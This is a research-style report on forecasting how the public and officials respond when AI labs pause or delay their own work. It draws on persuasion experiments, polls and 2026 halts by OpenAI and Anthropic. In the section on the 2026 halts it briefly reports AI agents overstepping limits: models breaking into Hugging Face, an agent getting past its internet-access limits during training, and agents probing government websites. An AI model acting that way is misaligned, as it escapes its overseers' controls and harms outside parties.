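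Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on current questions: whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its source, and each student read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated as trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated as trustworthy.

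The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three times, which left 122 readings of each kind. The table gives the percentage of readings after which opinion moved towards the article, minus the percentage after which it moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source, at once | Trusted source, next four weeks | Distrusted source, at once | Distrusted source, next four weeks |
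|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6 | −6.5 | 13.3 | +6.7 |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0 | −16.0 | 0.0 | +13.9 |
| Steel shortage | 22.9 | −11.4 | −3.8 | +15.4 |
| Cinemas | 12.9 | −9.7 | 16.7 | −6.7 |
| All four | 23.0 | −10.7 | 6.6 | +7.4 |

The trusted sources started 16.4 points ahead. After four weeks they had lost that advantage, with a total of 12.3 against 14.0 for the distrusted sources, though they kept slightly more than half of their original effect. The topic of cinemas was an exception, since a distrusted gossip columnist was at first slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine and then became less persuasive too. But each topic's figures come from only 25 to 36 readings.

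Students learned and forgot the facts at about the same rate whichever source they read. Most also remembered the sources. Among students who hadn't already agreed with a distrusted source, 55% could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a source's effect could fade even if students remembered the source, as long as they stopped thinking of it when they thought about the topic. Psychologists call this *dissociation*.

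Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland tested this in 1953. High school students heard a talk in favour of treating young offenders leniently, from a speaker introduced as a judge, an ordinary member of the audience or a man facing drug charges. The accused man, like Napolitano when he argued for leniency, was arguing in his own interest. Three weeks later, the judge's persuasive advantage over the accused man had disappeared among students who just gave their opinions again, but it returned among those who first heard the introduction again.

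### Whether distrusted sources really gain influence

The gap in influence between a trusted source and a distrusted one can close because the trusted source loses influence or because the distrusted one gains it. The *sleeper effect* is the second case, in which a message that people at first discounted because of its source later becomes more persuasive. Hovland and two colleagues reported one in 1949 among American soldiers who watched an army film. The film seemed to have changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

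In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) objected that the soldiers showed this on only some of the questions, and that nobody had predicted which ones. They ran seven experiments with 656 people in total. In one, a speaker argued against the widespread use of penicillin, and people heard that he was either a leading medical researcher or a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine.

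In the three experiments that included a trusted source, its influence fell over the next two weeks among people who had heard no counterarguments beforehand. The distrusted sources' influence stayed flat in all seven experiments, which were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Gillig and Greenwald also found that no earlier laboratory study had reported a statistically significant rise. They wrote that they did not know where such a rise might occur, if it occurs at all.

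One of their experiments shows how easily someone could mistake a recovery for a sleeper effect. A message in favour of huge doses of vitamin C at first made people agree less with it. Their agreement later rose, but it was still below that of people who had never heard the message. Similarly, people who suspect that a halt is a publicity stunt could become less worried about AI. If their worry later returns, the halt has still not persuaded them.

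Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988) eventually found conditions under which persuasion really did rise over time. People had to pick out the important arguments, learn only afterwards why they should distrust the message, and then immediately rate how trustworthy its source was.

In the last of their 17 experiments, students read an article against the four-day working week and an editor's note saying new research had proved the article's conclusion false. Six weeks later, students who had read the note after the article had moved towards the article's view, but those who had read the note first had not. Only about 8% of the students could recall what the note said.

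Pratkanis and colleagues explain this by treating the article and the note as opposing messages and proposing that the note's effect wears off sooner. If a reader sees the note first, she argues with the article as she reads it, so it has less effect on her to begin with. The rise is also small. In the other 16 experiments, which measured opinions within a single session, it averaged 0.065 standard deviations on their measure of the trend, even when the reason for distrust came last.

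Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets, with an average of 18 days before the first follow-up. Agreement with trusted sources fell by d = 0.21. Agreement with distrusted sources rose by d = 0.08, but it rose as much among people who had received no message, so the rise can't be attributed to the message. On average, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources closes mainly because agreement with trusted sources fades.

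The average includes some real rises in persuasion. These were larger when the message and the reason for distrusting it were both strong, when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for distrust came after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín also reanalysed Kelman and Hovland's data on the accused man. Agreement with him rose by 0.11 among students who heard no reminder and fell by 0.21 among those who did, though either change could be due to chance.

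A halt doesn't usually meet these conditions, because a headline about it names the laboratory at the start. The conditions are more likely to hold if someone reads a detailed account of what a model did, finds it alarming, and only then hears a critic dismiss it as hype. The effect of the criticism might then fade sooner than the alarm.

The initial gap between trusted and distrusted sources is about 0.35. By Kumkale and Albarracín's averages, it should shrink by 0.29 in two or three weeks, leaving about a sixth. If the halt's extra effect fades in the same proportion, 2 to 4 points become less than 1. This estimate is rough because the 0.35 and 0.29 come from different collections of experiments, so it supports little more than the conclusion that most of the extra effect fades.

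There may be exceptions. Albarracín (2017) argues that the traditional idea of the sleeper effect is incomplete because a credible source's influence may also emerge late. This could happen if weak arguments limit a trusted speaker's influence at first and people later forget that the arguments were weak. A laboratory that halts and publishes a thin report might benefit from this, but a forecaster shouldn't count on it.

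### Why agreement based on arguments lasts longer

Someone who accepts a warning because she trusts the speaker loses her only reason to believe it when she stops thinking about who said it. If she had worked through the evidence instead, she would have several reasons and could forget one or two without changing her mind.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested this with students who read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching to a three-term year. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while others expected to discuss something else.

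At first, students who expected to discuss the proposal moved further when they read more arguments, while the others moved further when they liked the administrator. About ten days later, someone telephoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion survey. Among students who had read the likable administrator, the change in opinion was:

| What students expected to discuss | At once | About ten days later |
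|---|---|---|
| The proposal in the interview | 2.48 | 2.78 |
| Another topic | 2.59 | 1.65 |

The two groups had changed by almost the same amount on the first day, so a survey taken only then would have missed the later difference. The first group kept all of its change (the small rise could easily be chance), while the second lost more than a third. Chaiken varied how likable the administrator was rather than what he stood to lose, so applying this result to a halt assumes that trust in a self-sacrificing speaker fades the way liking does.

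If it does, a halt could win agreement quickly but not keep it for long, because people seem to study a speaker's arguments less closely when they already trust him for giving something up. A laboratory that wants the effect to last should give people a reason to read its evidence, for instance by explaining how the danger would affect their own work.

Two experiments that tested political messages, rather than their sources, show how much the rate of fading can vary. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas to randomly assign when and how heavily his television advertisements ran in different parts of the state. They polled about 1,000 voters a day. A heavy week of advertising raised his support by roughly five percentage points, but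 almost none of that increase remained a week or so later.

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had members of the public and people in policy-related professions read newspaper opinion articles. About half of the immediate effect on their opinions remained after ten days, and most of that remained after a month.

The contrast fits the idea that arguments last longer than impressions, since an opinion article has room to make an argument and a short advertisement has almost none. But the studies differ in other ways. The voters in the Perry experiment saw competing news every day and were choosing a candidate, while the article readers were answering questions about policies that many had probably thought very little about. Neither experiment compared a trusted source with a distrusted one, so they show how fast a message's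 effect fades, but not how fast a trusted speaker's advantage fades.

A forecaster should therefore use separate fading rates for the warning and the halt. Suppose the arguments in a warning raise support for compulsory safety tests by 4 points, and the halt adds another 3. If half of the first effect and a sixth of the second survive a month, support will be 2.5 points higher than it would have been without either, with 2 points from the arguments and 0.5 from the halt. If most people see only a headline, even the effect of the arguments may fade as quickly as that of Perry's advertisements did.

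### What changes while a halt continues and when it ends

In most of the experiments on sources, people received the message once or in a single session. A halt can last for months, and journalists may mention it whenever they write about the laboratory. Each mention works somewhat like the introduction that Kelman and Hovland repeated, because it reminds people who gave the warning and what the laboratory gave up. The halt's extra effect should then fade more slowly. This is an inference, since no source in these experiments kept up a sacrifice.

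Research on misinformation offers some indirect support. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes experiments in which people read a message preparing them for false claims about climate science. Some received the message again about ten days later, to test whether this would make its effect fade less by day 30. As the title indicates, boosters that strengthened memory made the protection last longer. But these boosters repeated the message itself, while many stories about a continuing halt will repeat only that the laboratory has stopped.

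Reminders also sustain distrust, because people who think a laboratory halted its work for publicity will remember that suspicion each time they read about the halt. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when thinking of either the speaker or the position brings the other to mind. A halt may be such a case, because it is hard to remember that a laboratory stopped its work without remembering the laboratory. A general belief that AI is dangerous is easier to separate from its source.

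Reminders depend on news coverage, though. If journalists lose interest after the first week, a six-week halt will remind people little more than a one-week halt would. An opinion poll that mentions the halt just before asking about AI policy also reminds people of it, so it will probably find a larger effect than a poll that doesn't.

When the laboratory resumes, it sends a new message, and people may take this to mean that it has fixed the problem or that the problem was never serious. Take the listener whose belief in the danger rose from 0.30 to 0.77 after a halt. Suppose she thinks the laboratory would restart within two months with probability 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.90 if it isn't. When it restarts, her belief should fall to

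(0.77 × 0.30) / (0.77 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.90) = 0.231 / 0.438 ≈ 0.53

The restart has undone about half of the halt's effect, even if she has forgotten nothing. If the laboratory had published its conditions for restarting and outside inspectors confirmed that it had met them, she might think a restart almost as likely if the danger were real (0.80) as if it were not. Her belief in the danger would then fall only to about 0.75.

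She would still have less reason to support a slowdown, because she might think the danger was real but the laboratory had dealt with it. So a restart can lower support for a policy without damaging the laboratory's credibility.

Anthropic announced that it planned to end its delay in January 2027, so a restart on time would surprise few people and should change their beliefs less than an unexpected one. But Amodei tied the length of the delay to the company's progress, so restarting on schedule would imply that the company had made enough progress, and people who doubted this could conclude that the delay had been for show. No experiment described here has tested how people respond when a speaker ends a sacrifice, so the size of this effect is a guess.

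## Predict how the public responds when an AI lab halts its own work

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, delayed or withheld work on their most advanced models at least five times in 2026. These halts differed in what the labs gave up, what prompted them and how much outsiders could see, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the public to respond to them all in the same way.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI first paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* briefly mentions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the August pause lasted two weeks and covered one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

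In September, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training and some other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

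On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public between February and June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 November, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model.

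| Halt | Likely cost | Trigger | What outsiders can check | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Part of its lead, by Amodei's account | Choice | Whether the public could use the model | About four months | Sales of other models |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Later releases | Incident | The attack, but not the pause | Two weeks, longer for one large run | Other training, sales |
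| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Later releases | Incident | Very little | Open-ended | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a model close to release | Researchers' concerns | Whether the model comes out | Open-ended | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | Later release of the next model | Choice | The disclosure in its prospectus, but not the original date | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, sales |

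OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence of what the company believes, because almost any company would stop for a while after its software had attacked somebody. Judging by the Engagious focus groups, the incidents probably worried people more than the pauses did.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra should be better evidence of sincerity. People can easily picture the lost sales from a nearly finished product, and they can see that it isn't on sale. OpenAI is also less closely associated with warnings than Anthropic. The obvious alternative explanation is that the model didn't work well enough, although unauthorised behaviour would be a strange fault for a company to invent.

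Anthropic's November delay has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. No incident forced it, but the public can't miss the model because nobody has started training it.

### What the November delay cost

The halt probably cost little for a company of Anthropic's size. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion, a little over 1% of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. The true cost could be lower if customers wait for the model, or higher if they switch to a rival and stay there.

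Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. Anthropic also makes more progress in six weeks than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

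Most people won't make either calculation. They will read "six weeks", which sounds short.

How Anthropic used the extra time also affects what we can conclude from the delay. In its October prospectus, the company said it delayed the model to protect its intellectual property and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates) from theft. In his essay, Amodei also cited better alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

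A company would want to stop thieves even if its models could never escape human control. Suppose a listener starts with a 0.30 belief that they could. She thinks Anthropic would have delayed with probability 0.40 if that danger is real and 0.30 if it isn't, because it would want to protect its secrets in either case. Her belief should rise only to

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.33 ≈ 0.36

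The staff transfers are better evidence of concern about control, because some of those people had been making models more capable. But outsiders can't easily see how much the lab gave up by moving them, either.

Tech Trenches is otherwise scornful of the delay but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside the company could in principle confirm the rest of the company's account, but thezvi complains that labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator with only partial access can't rule out that the run was late for some other reason.

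### What people expected and what they may suspect

The fairest way to measure the delay's effect on public opinion would be to compare responses to the same essay with and without the delay. Amodei's September essay comes close to the version without it, since he argued for slowing down but didn't postpone a training run. However, people had heard two more months of AI news by November, so any difference in opinion after the two essays couldn't be attributed to the delay alone.

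The delay was also less surprising than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI had already paused twice, Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and the prospectus had disclosed the postponement. But most of the public doesn't read prospectuses and probably first heard about the delay on 30 November, so people who follow AI closely should have changed their minds least.

Some of them might still have been surprised that Anthropic acted alone. thezvi thinks the prospectus describes slowing down as something for the whole industry to do, and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

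The timing encouraged suspicion, because Anthropic had completed the largest initial share offering on record 11 days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of the essay. That rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, or even reacted to it, since anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about it. The Business Times describes a rebound from a fall the week before, and mentions a report that Anthropic was about to announce something on encryption. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy.

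A reader who knows only that a company made a sacrifice and that its share price rose 16% the same day may decide that it sacrificed nothing. The price could have risen for several reasons, but many people will judge the sacrifice by it anyway.

Accusations that Anthropic frightens people to get favourable rules were familiar too. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) traces one to David Sacks in 2025. It also includes a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is happening in public and most people are wary of the industry. His objection to the strongest version of the charge is reasonable, but it probably won't reach many people who have heard the charge.

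Anthropic can't count on sympathy from people who want AI slowed, either. Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. So the company faced critics who thought its precautions were far too weak, as well as those who thought the danger was exaggerated.

Party loyalty was a smaller obstacle, although Trump had by then called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, the Los Angeles Times reports, so his opposition would probably persuade few people outside his own party.

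### How many people the delay might persuade

These judgements put the delay's effect near the bottom of the earlier range of 2 to 4 points among people who have just heard about it. The company's sacrifice was real but hard to see, people could easily think of other motives, and the company was already known for worrying.

A poll of the whole public would show less:

change in the poll = points gained among those who hear × share who hear × share of the effect that lasts

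The following figures are an illustration. To be generous, start with a d of 0.20, or 8 points, which is twice the top of the earlier range. Suppose that 69% of people hear of the delay, because that many had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. (This is probably too high for one decision by one company.) Suppose also that half of the effect survives a month because the delay stays in the news. The result is

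8 × 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 points

If the effect is 2 points among people who hear about the halt, which is closer to what the evidence supports, the estimate is 2 × 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points. The table shows the generous case with different inputs.

| Change to the generous case | Points after a month |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Adds 4 points among those who hear | 1.4 |
| Adds 2 points among those who hear | 0.7 |
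| 30% of people hear | 1.2 |
| Everyone hears | 4.0 |
| A sixth of the effect lasts | 0.9 |
| All of the effect lasts | 5.5 |
| Adds 2 points, 30% hear and a sixth lasts | 0.1 |

A first reaction of 2 points would not grow even if everyone heard about the delay and nobody forgot it. The size of the first reaction therefore matters a great deal, and researchers know less about it than about any other input.

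Suspicion could also cancel the effect. If four-fifths of the people who hear about the halt become 3 points more supportive of a slowdown and the suspicious fifth become 12 points less supportive, the average doesn't change.

A reasonable forecast is that the November delay will raise support for slowing AI by about 1 point in the first days, with less than half a point of that rise left by the end of December. This assumes that the delay raises support by 2 points among the half of the public that hears of it, and that about a quarter of the effect lasts. Support for a complete stop to AI development, which Amodei argued against in the same essay, should rise even less.

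A halt can attract attention as well as make the speaker more credible. According to Tech Trenches, every outlet ran the same headline about Anthropic delaying its next model. An essay proposing five principles for legislation would presumably have reached fewer people without the delay.

Suppose the essay's arguments move those who hear them by 4 points, and the delay raises the share who hear them from 40% to 60%. That adds 0.8 points to the poll. If the delay also makes the speaker more credible, and this moves that 60% by another 3 points, the poll rises by a further 1.8. If half of the first effect and a sixth of the second remain after a month, they amount to 0.4 and 0.3 points. On these invented figures, slightly more of the delay's lasting effect comes from publicity than from trust.

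A lab that gives up more doesn't always get more publicity. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei wrote publicly about the four months lost by withholding Mythos only months afterwards, in a post on X, while the six-week delay got a news cycle of its own. OpenAI also drew attention to the subject on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay hours after Amodei's, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Some readers would take the rivals' agreement as confirmation, while others would suspect that both stood to gain from sounding powerful.

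The forecast should go up if Anthropic extends the delay beyond January. An extension would cost the company more, surprise people more and put its announced schedule at risk, though it would also renew suspicion that the model wasn't ready.

### Where public opinion already stood

All the polls below predate the November announcement, so they give the starting point for the forecast and can't test it.

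| Poll | When | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development or speed it up | 72% slow, 8% speed up |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, with very few wanting to stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing it would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
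| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published 21 October 2026 | Adults on an Ipsos panel | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

When Vox reported the 2023 result, its writer recalled that only five months earlier, suggesting a slowdown had been practically taboo in the tech industry. So much of the public wanted to slow AI years before the AI labs asked for it.

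Support for slowing down was 72% in a 2023 poll and 55% in a 2026 poll, but the difference doesn't show that support fell. The first poll asked voters to choose between slowing down and speeding up. The second asked all adults whether slowing down would be good or bad, and 32% were unsure or didn't answer. Among people who took a side in 2023, 90% wanted to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 89% of those who thought the pace was wrong said it was too fast. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, but the results show no sign of a large swing in either direction.

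Surveys that repeat the same question are better for finding a trend. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Only 9% were more excited, the lowest share since Pew began asking in 2021. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society also reached its highest level in September, though that series began only in March. People were probably becoming slightly more uneasy. Pew's survey came before both the attack on Hugging Face and the autumn's pauses.

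Small differences between poll questions can hide any effect of a halt. In September, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said a positive one. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, with almost nobody undecided.

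Negative answers were therefore 18 points higher in the second poll, and positive answers were 31 points higher. Most of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked the question, since opinion could hardly have moved so far in both directions in a month. Someone who compared only the negative figures might think that OpenAI's September halts had alarmed millions of people.

### How much room is left for opinion to change

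When most people already agree with a warning, it can't convert many more. This ceiling is a reason to expect little change from a halt, but the arithmetic alone would still leave some room, even at the 2023 level. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of d = 0.10 would raise support by 3.9 points from 55%, 3.3 points from 72% and 2.7 points from 80%.

The greater limit on a halt's effect is that the people left to persuade are hard to convince. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 13% thought slowing AI would be a bad thing. Many of them have presumably heard the warnings and rejected them, and another lab's delay gives them little new to consider.

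The 32% who were unsure or didn't answer look more promising. A halt would add 3 points to total support by winning over about one in eleven of them. If only 69% of the group hear about the halt, it would have to win over about one in seven of those who do. The share who hear could be even lower, because people without an opinion on AI may be less likely than others to follow news about it.

A halt can still affect people who already want a slowdown. It might make them more certain or make AI a higher priority for them, but neither change would show up in the percentage who favour slowing down. Suppose 64% think AI is developing too fast both before and after a halt, but the share who would change their vote over the issue rises from 5% to 8%. A pollster who asked only about the pace of AI would miss that increase, though it could matter to a candidate in a close race.

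A halt has more room to strengthen people's existing concern about AI than to spread that concern to others. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but only 17% called it extremely bad. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A halt can't add many people to that group, though it could move some from "very" to "extremely".

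People may also support a slowdown without having thought about what they would give up for it. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Yet most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so many Americans evidently want both safety and a lead.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Some people may find it reassuring that a company can wait that long and still be ahead. Others may decide they wanted a slower pace only if China slowed down too.

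How much room there is to change people's beliefs also depends on which danger the lab cites. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A delay to protect model weights fits the hacking risk, which most people already accept. There is far more room to change beliefs about extinction, but messages about extinction had the least potential to mobilise people in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

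Trust in the companies may have the most room to rise. In the 2023 poll, 82% of voters didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and in September 2026 the CBS poll found that people still tended not to expect companies to manage AI responsibly on their own. These questions come close to measuring how people see the companies' motives, but someone can distrust a company because she thinks it is greedy, careless or unable to resist its competitors. A halt is better evidence against greed and carelessness than against an inability to resist competitors.

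If a halt raises trust, it could weaken support for regulation, since people who think laboratories will stop by themselves have less reason to want a law requiring it. Amodei tried to prevent this by writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Someone who sees only the headline will miss that sentence, so a pollster should ask separately whether the halt made people trust the laboratory more and whether it made them think the government didn't need to regulate it.

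## Predict how officials and other decision-makers respond

A halt that barely moves national opinion could still matter if it persuades five senators. But most of the experiments on sources tested students or survey panelists, and officials differ from both in ways that could make a halt more or less persuasive to them.

### Why officials may react differently

A student in one of these experiments usually reads a single message from a stranger and faces no consequences if she misjudges it. A senator who works on technology policy knows how a laboratory makes its money and what it wants in the next bill. She can compare what its lobbyists say with what they told her last year, and they have a reason not to exaggerate because they will meet her again.

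She also has staff to check their claims, and other companies will give her the opposite advice. Anthropic's chief executive endorsed three bills to tighten export controls, including those on Nvidia's chips, in the essay that announced the company's delay. The Business Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive was due to brief three House committees in private the next day.

Officials can investigate a halt in ways the public can't. A congressional committee could ask Anthropic for its original training schedule and question the people who changed it. Lupia's conditions for believing a speaker included a chance of verification and a penalty for lying, and a committee can provide both. A halt may therefore be stronger evidence to officials who investigate it than to people who only read about it.

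But officials know more about what the laboratory stands to gain, and many already have firm opinions. In Kumkale and colleagues' analysis, a source's credibility made the least difference to people who had both an opinion and a lot of knowledge.

Officials also act for reasons other than whether they believe a warning. A senator may believe a warning but vote against a safety bill because her party's leaders oppose it, or doubt the warning but vote for the bill because her voters are worried. Forecasters should therefore predict what officials will believe separately from what they will do.

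### How evidence changes officials' beliefs

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with Brazilian local governments for *How Research Affects Policy*. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then learned the result of a real study and gave a new estimate.

On average, officials put about two-thirds of the weight on what they already thought and one-third on the study. A mayor who expected a gain of 0.3 standard deviations and read a study that found 0.6 would move to about 0.4. But 28% of officials didn't change their estimate, and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Rounding may explain some of this, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

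Officials gave more weight to larger studies, so they paid some attention to the quality of the evidence. They also gave the second study they saw 30% less weight than the first. If officials respond to halts the same way, the second laboratory to stop will influence them less than the first did.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or people who run aid programmes. Before seeing any evidence, the policymakers expected better results from aid programmes than the researchers did. They were also more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

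Participants then saw hypothetical results that were randomly set to be better or worse than they had expected. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. These biases did not differ significantly between policymakers, researchers and a separate online sample. This is some reason to think findings from survey panels carry over to officials, but a sample of about 80 policymakers could easily miss a moderate difference.

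An official who is counting on AI for economic growth may give too little weight to a warning about AI because it is bad news for him. However, Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among the Brazilian officials. Neither experiment varied who presented the evidence, so they can't show how officials respond to a speaker whose warning goes against his own interest.

### How information changes what officials do

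The second Brazilian experiment measured policy as well as beliefs. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such reminders.

About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the probability by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about 20 points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the gain was only about 4 points.

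Mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, and so did their tax staff. This suggests that information can reach an official's advisers as well as the official. But better beliefs may not be why mayors used the letters, because the session may simply have reminded them that they wanted to collect more tax.

Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, and few people object to them. The mayors also heard about them at an event run by an association they trusted. A law that let the government stop a company's training run would be much more contentious, so officials who change their beliefs should act on them less often.

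Legislators may also act on what their voters think, whatever they believe themselves. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. The experiment recorded only votes, so it can't show whether any legislators changed their minds about the proposals.

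A halt could therefore influence legislators through public opinion, but the effect will be small if it moves opinion by only a point. In September, most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast. A campaigner might do better to show a legislator how many of her constituents think so than to wait for a halt to increase the number.

### When companies ask for rules on themselves

Some political scientists treat lobbying as a source of information for legislators, who don't have time to study every bill. Legislators learn little when a company opposes a rule on itself, because they expected the opposition. They would learn more if the company asked for the rule, as they would if Calvert's biased adviser unexpectedly advised against the option he favors.

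Joint support from groups that usually oppose each other can be informative for a similar reason. If a chemical company and an environmental group support the same bill, it probably won't ruin the industry or leave rivers unprotected, because one of them would have objected. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz found that congressional committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters represented a wide range of interests. Lobbyists may also prefer to support bills that look likely to succeed, so the diversity of supporters may not have caused the committees to act.

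Such a coalition can still fail. In 2007, General Electric, Duke Energy and other large companies joined environmental groups to ask for national limits on greenhouse gases. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

Anthropic's critics give the less flattering explanation, that the rule will hurt competitors more. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers want the ban because it closes the legal shops. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the law and argued that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris, the market leader.

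Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $200 million a year. A laboratory with revenue of $60 billion can afford it, but several start-ups have to close. If having fewer competitors is worth $300 million a year to the laboratory, it gains a net $100 million a year from a rule that looks like a sacrifice.

A halt is harder to explain this way because it costs the laboratory money and costs its rivals nothing. David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, made a similar distinction in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI's later pause and Anthropic's delay at least partly met that challenge.

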